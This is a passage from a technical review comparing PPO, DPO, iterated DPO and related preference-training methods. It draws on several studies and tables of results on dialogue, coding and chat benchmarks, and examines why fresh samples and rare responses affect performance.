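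In iterated DPO, the policy writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and the policy trained on them becomes the reference model for the next round. Iterated DPO matched PPO on safety, so outdated or unfamiliar training responses probably caused much of the gap between standard DPO and PPO. But it remained far less helpful than PPO, even though both methods used fresh samples and a reward model. The loss, sampling in only a few large rounds, or other settings could explain the rest of the gap.

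The difference was smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A reward model not used in training gave the starting model an average score of 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Human evaluators preferred PPO's answers by 45% to 29%.

PPO's performance also depended on the breadth of the preference data. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one subset of the pairs, PPO's score fell to 0.602, which erased more than half of its gain over the starting model. DPO lost most of its gain, falling to 0.544.

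In another of their tests, PPO without a KL penalty still scored 0.705, well above DPO, which casts doubt on the idea that the penalty explains PPO's advantage. The penalty may matter more for particular rare responses, but these scores are averages over prompts and can't show whether it does.

### Programming problems

Xu and colleagues also trained Code Llama models on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. For APPS, the table gives the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests.

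| Problems and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory, 7 billion | 30.0% | | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, introductory, 13 billion | 33.7% | | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, introductory, 34 billion | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition, 34 billion | 3.9% | | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 34 billion | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

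PPO and DPO learned from different feedback. PPO tested every program it sampled and rewarded only those that passed all the tests. On CodeContests, standard DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, so it got no feedback on its own programs. Iterated DPO also tested sampled programs, but if none of its five attempts at an APPS problem passed, it used the dataset's solution as the preferred response. On the hardest problems, it therefore trained on programs that the policy might hardly ever write. PPO also went through the problems up to 16 times, compared with once for DPO.

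After one pass, the DPO policy wrote many meaningless fragments of code. This resembles harmful likelihood displacement, but Xu and colleagues did not track which responses gained probability. They tested the effect of unfamiliar data more directly with the 13-billion-parameter model on APPS. DPO solved an average of 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from a fine-tuned model closer to the preference data. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting models.

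PPO's lead also depended on careful tuning. With small batches and without rescaling the advantages, PPO reduced the largest model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, well below iterated DPO's score. Larger batches, rescaled advantages and a reference model that slowly followed the policy raised the score to 44.4%. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a language model for statistics, reports similar sensitivity in GRPO. The model's developers switched to DPO after GRPO gave unreliable gains, though they used different data for the two methods.

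A correct program for a hard problem is often a rare response, so these results are more relevant here than dialogue scores. PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning at all three APPS difficulty levels with a 7-billion-parameter model, but it more than doubled the score on competition problems with a 34-billion-parameter model. Plausibly, the larger model produced passing programs often enough for PPO to reinforce them. Zhao and colleagues draw a related distinction between making useful behaviour reachable and improving behaviour a policy already reaches. But Xu and colleagues did not measure how probable the correct programs were before training. The tests also measured correctness almost perfectly, so the results provide little evidence about errors in a learned reward.

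### How much the choice of method matters

Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on each of five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same labelled pairs they used for DPO, and PPO sampled responses to the same prompts. The table shows average scores over 11 benchmarks; the starting model averaged 56.8.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
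|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset made a much larger difference, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

The gap between PPO and DPO was larger in some categories than on average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 points higher in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe but DPO reduced safety more.

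In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO's lead over DPO was as large on UltraFeedback, the best of the datasets, as on any other. These results don't support the claim that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good, although the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites them as evidence for it. PPO also scored higher on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 64.9 to DPO's 64.1, although Ivison and colleagues write in one sentence that DPO won.

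Better reward models improved PPO only slightly. When the reward model grew from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters, PPO's average score rose from 62.2 to 62.8. The gain over the starting model from choosing the best of 16 samples rose more, from 5.8 to 10.3 points. Longer training against the reward model improved results on AlpacaEval but lowered them on GSM8K and IFEval, a sign of over-optimisation that AlpacaEval alone would not reveal.

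Ivison and colleagues also tested PPO with unfamiliar prompts, and it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62% when they used prompts from that benchmark's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback's own, possibly because it generalised poorly to them. Unlabelled prompts are therefore useful only if the reward model can score the responses to them accurately.

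The study measures average performance and does not directly test rare responses. The nearest evidence is that models trained with PPO were far more likely than those trained with DPO to reason step by step on mathematics problems, even when the prompt contained no examples of such reasoning. This is a difference in how often the models produce a whole kind of response, and it may explain part of PPO's lead in reasoning.

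### Fresh samples and downward pushes

Tajwar and colleagues came closer to testing rare responses by controlling how often the reference model wrote the best ones. They also separated two features that PPO combines: training on fresh samples and lowering the probability of responses that score poorly. DPO shares the second feature, which they call a negative gradient.

Their simplest experiment used an artificial language of 100 tokens, with ten tokens per response and a reward they knew exactly. They tested two versions of the reward, one highest for tokens the reference model rarely used and the other highest for tokens it used often. The policy repeatedly sampled several responses and learned to imitate the best. With the same total amount of data, small batches from the latest policy worked better than large batches that became outdated during training. Outdated samples slowed learning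 much more when the best tokens were rare.

They then trained language models with PPO in three tasks where the true reward depended only on length. In the first, shorter responses were always better, so the reference model rarely produced the best ones. Fresher samples led to shorter responses and faster learning. In the second, the best length was the average length in the dataset, and the age of the samples made little difference. The third also rewarded short responses, but 95% of the responses in the preference data were artificially shortened, so the data no longer resembled the reference model's output. Fresher samples helped most in this task.

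These experiments are good evidence that fresh samples matter more when the best responses are rare. But length is an unusually easy case, because a reward model can learn it from ordinary pairs and a policy can shorten its responses gradually, with a higher reward at each step. PPO would have more trouble finding a rare response if no similar responses scored well.

Reusing samples did less harm than using outdated ones. PPO did about as well with eight gradient steps on the same samples as with one. Methods that only imitate the best samples improved with a little reuse but got worse with too much. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's clipping.

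To isolate the effect of the negative gradient, one study compared offline DPO with offline supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. DPO did much better when the best response lengths were rare and about the same when they were common. DPO also raised a separate reward model's scores more than supervised fine-tuning did, with both a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

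Tajwar and colleagues tracked how training changed the probability of responses. In the artificial language, training on a few prompts made preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Training on more prompts could make both less likely and other responses more likely. Both also became less likely in the Pythia experiment. In the Mistral experiment, preferred responses became more likely. The researchers attribute this to a larger model and to pairs whose responses differed more. They also argue that a negative gradient shifts probability mainly to the policy's most likely responses. This is the squeezing effect again, but they see it as a way to concentrate quickly on good responses, which works only if the most likely responses are good.

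The two features worked best together. In both tasks that rewarded short responses, DPO trained on fresh pairs labelled by a reward model learned faster than offline DPO or PPO and reached a better result. Fresh samples therefore helped even without PPO's loss. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, iterated DPO usually did worse than PPO, but it drew new samples in only a few rounds and the tasks were harder.

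### Whether the order of the samples matters

The benefit of fresh samples could come from the wider range of responses they cover. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair an online run generated and training an offline policy on the same pairs in random order. The starting model, loss and labels were also the same, so training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run.

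Shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the ordinary offline dataset on three of four tasks. On the fourth, which used Chatbot Arena data, they came much closer to online performance. Coverage of the whole dataset therefore can't explain the gap between online and offline training by itself. It also matters whether the policy is likely to write a response when it trains on it. The samples don't have to come from the exact current policy, though, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

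Tang and colleagues trained a new offline policy on pairs of responses generated by the final online policy. Although the online policy was much better than the starting model, the new offline policy was only slightly better.

Shuffled pairs did about as well as online training when Tang and colleagues instead used a loss that only imitates the preferred response. One possible reason is that this loss never directly lowers the probability of a rejected response. With IPO, shuffling means that training often lowers the probability of responses the current policy would rarely write, which is when squeezing is strongest. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

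Their main measure, the win rate, is an average, but they also tracked how likely the model was to produce the preferred responses in the original dataset. These responses became less likely in every experiment, and the drop was largest in offline training. In online training, the preference model that labelled the fresh samples became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data.

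### Offline training with a moving reference model

Liu and colleagues challenge the view that online sampling is necessary. They made two changes to DPO, GRPO and a related method. They regularly replaced the reference model with the policy from the previous step, and they clipped the ratio of each token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A token contributes no gradient if its ratio is below 0.22 or above 4.48, whereas PPO's clipping would still allow a gradient that brings the ratio back towards 1.

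In the chat experiments, the reference model changed at every step. DPO's implicit reward therefore measured only the policy's most recent change, so the loss no longer kept the policy close to the original model.

The online and offline versions used about the same number of training examples, all labelled by the same reward model. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and method | Win rate | Offline | Offline with both changes | Online |
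|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion, DPO | Length-adjusted | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| | Unadjusted | 16.1% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, GRPO | Length-adjusted | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |
| | Unadjusted | 12.6% | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion, DPO | Length-adjusted | 56.6% | 67.5% | 66.5% |
| | Unadjusted | 45.2% | 61.4% | 74.2% |

The modified offline methods matched online training on the length-adjusted measure, and the GRPO version took less than a sixth of the time. The unadjusted results were less favourable to the offline methods, especially for Gemma. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, but matching online training also required clipping.

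Liu and colleagues motivate both changes with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. They prove that the clipped part of PPO's objective is a special case of a sampling rule based on that theory. Their experiments test the training method, but not whether people perceive a model's responses as the theory describes.

They also used GRPO in place of PPO. In *AgentArk* (2026), PPO and GRPO finished within 0.7 percentage points of each other when they used the same reward on mathematics and medical questions. This gives limited support for applying the GRPO results to PPO, because neither method in that comparison learned from stored responses.

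A mathematics experiment tested how old the samples could be by having a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generate new answers only once every 64 steps. With both changes, the model reached 59.3% accuracy, the same as with ordinary online GRPO. Training collapsed when the reference model was updated at every step, so updates had to be 12 to 24 steps apart. The experiment shows that sampling can be less frequent, but it doesn't show that sampling is unnecessary, because the answers still came from fairly recent versions of the policy.

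The chat results show that a fixed dataset can be enough for good average performance, but only if the data is suitable. The stored responses for the Llama model came from an untuned copy of the same model. For the larger Gemma model, responses from a smaller Gemma model worked well. When it was trained on responses from Llama instead, the modified DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.3%, about ten points below online training.

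Liu and colleagues also divided the stored responses into quarters by their average log-probability per token under the reference model. Training on the least probable quarter worked significantly worse than training on the rest, even though the typical token in that quarter still had a probability of roughly 36% to 70%. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to clipping, which removes more of the training signal when the responses are improbable. The method therefore works best as a substitute for fresh samples when the policy is already likely to write the stored responses. The experiments don't show that it can teach a policy to write rare ones.
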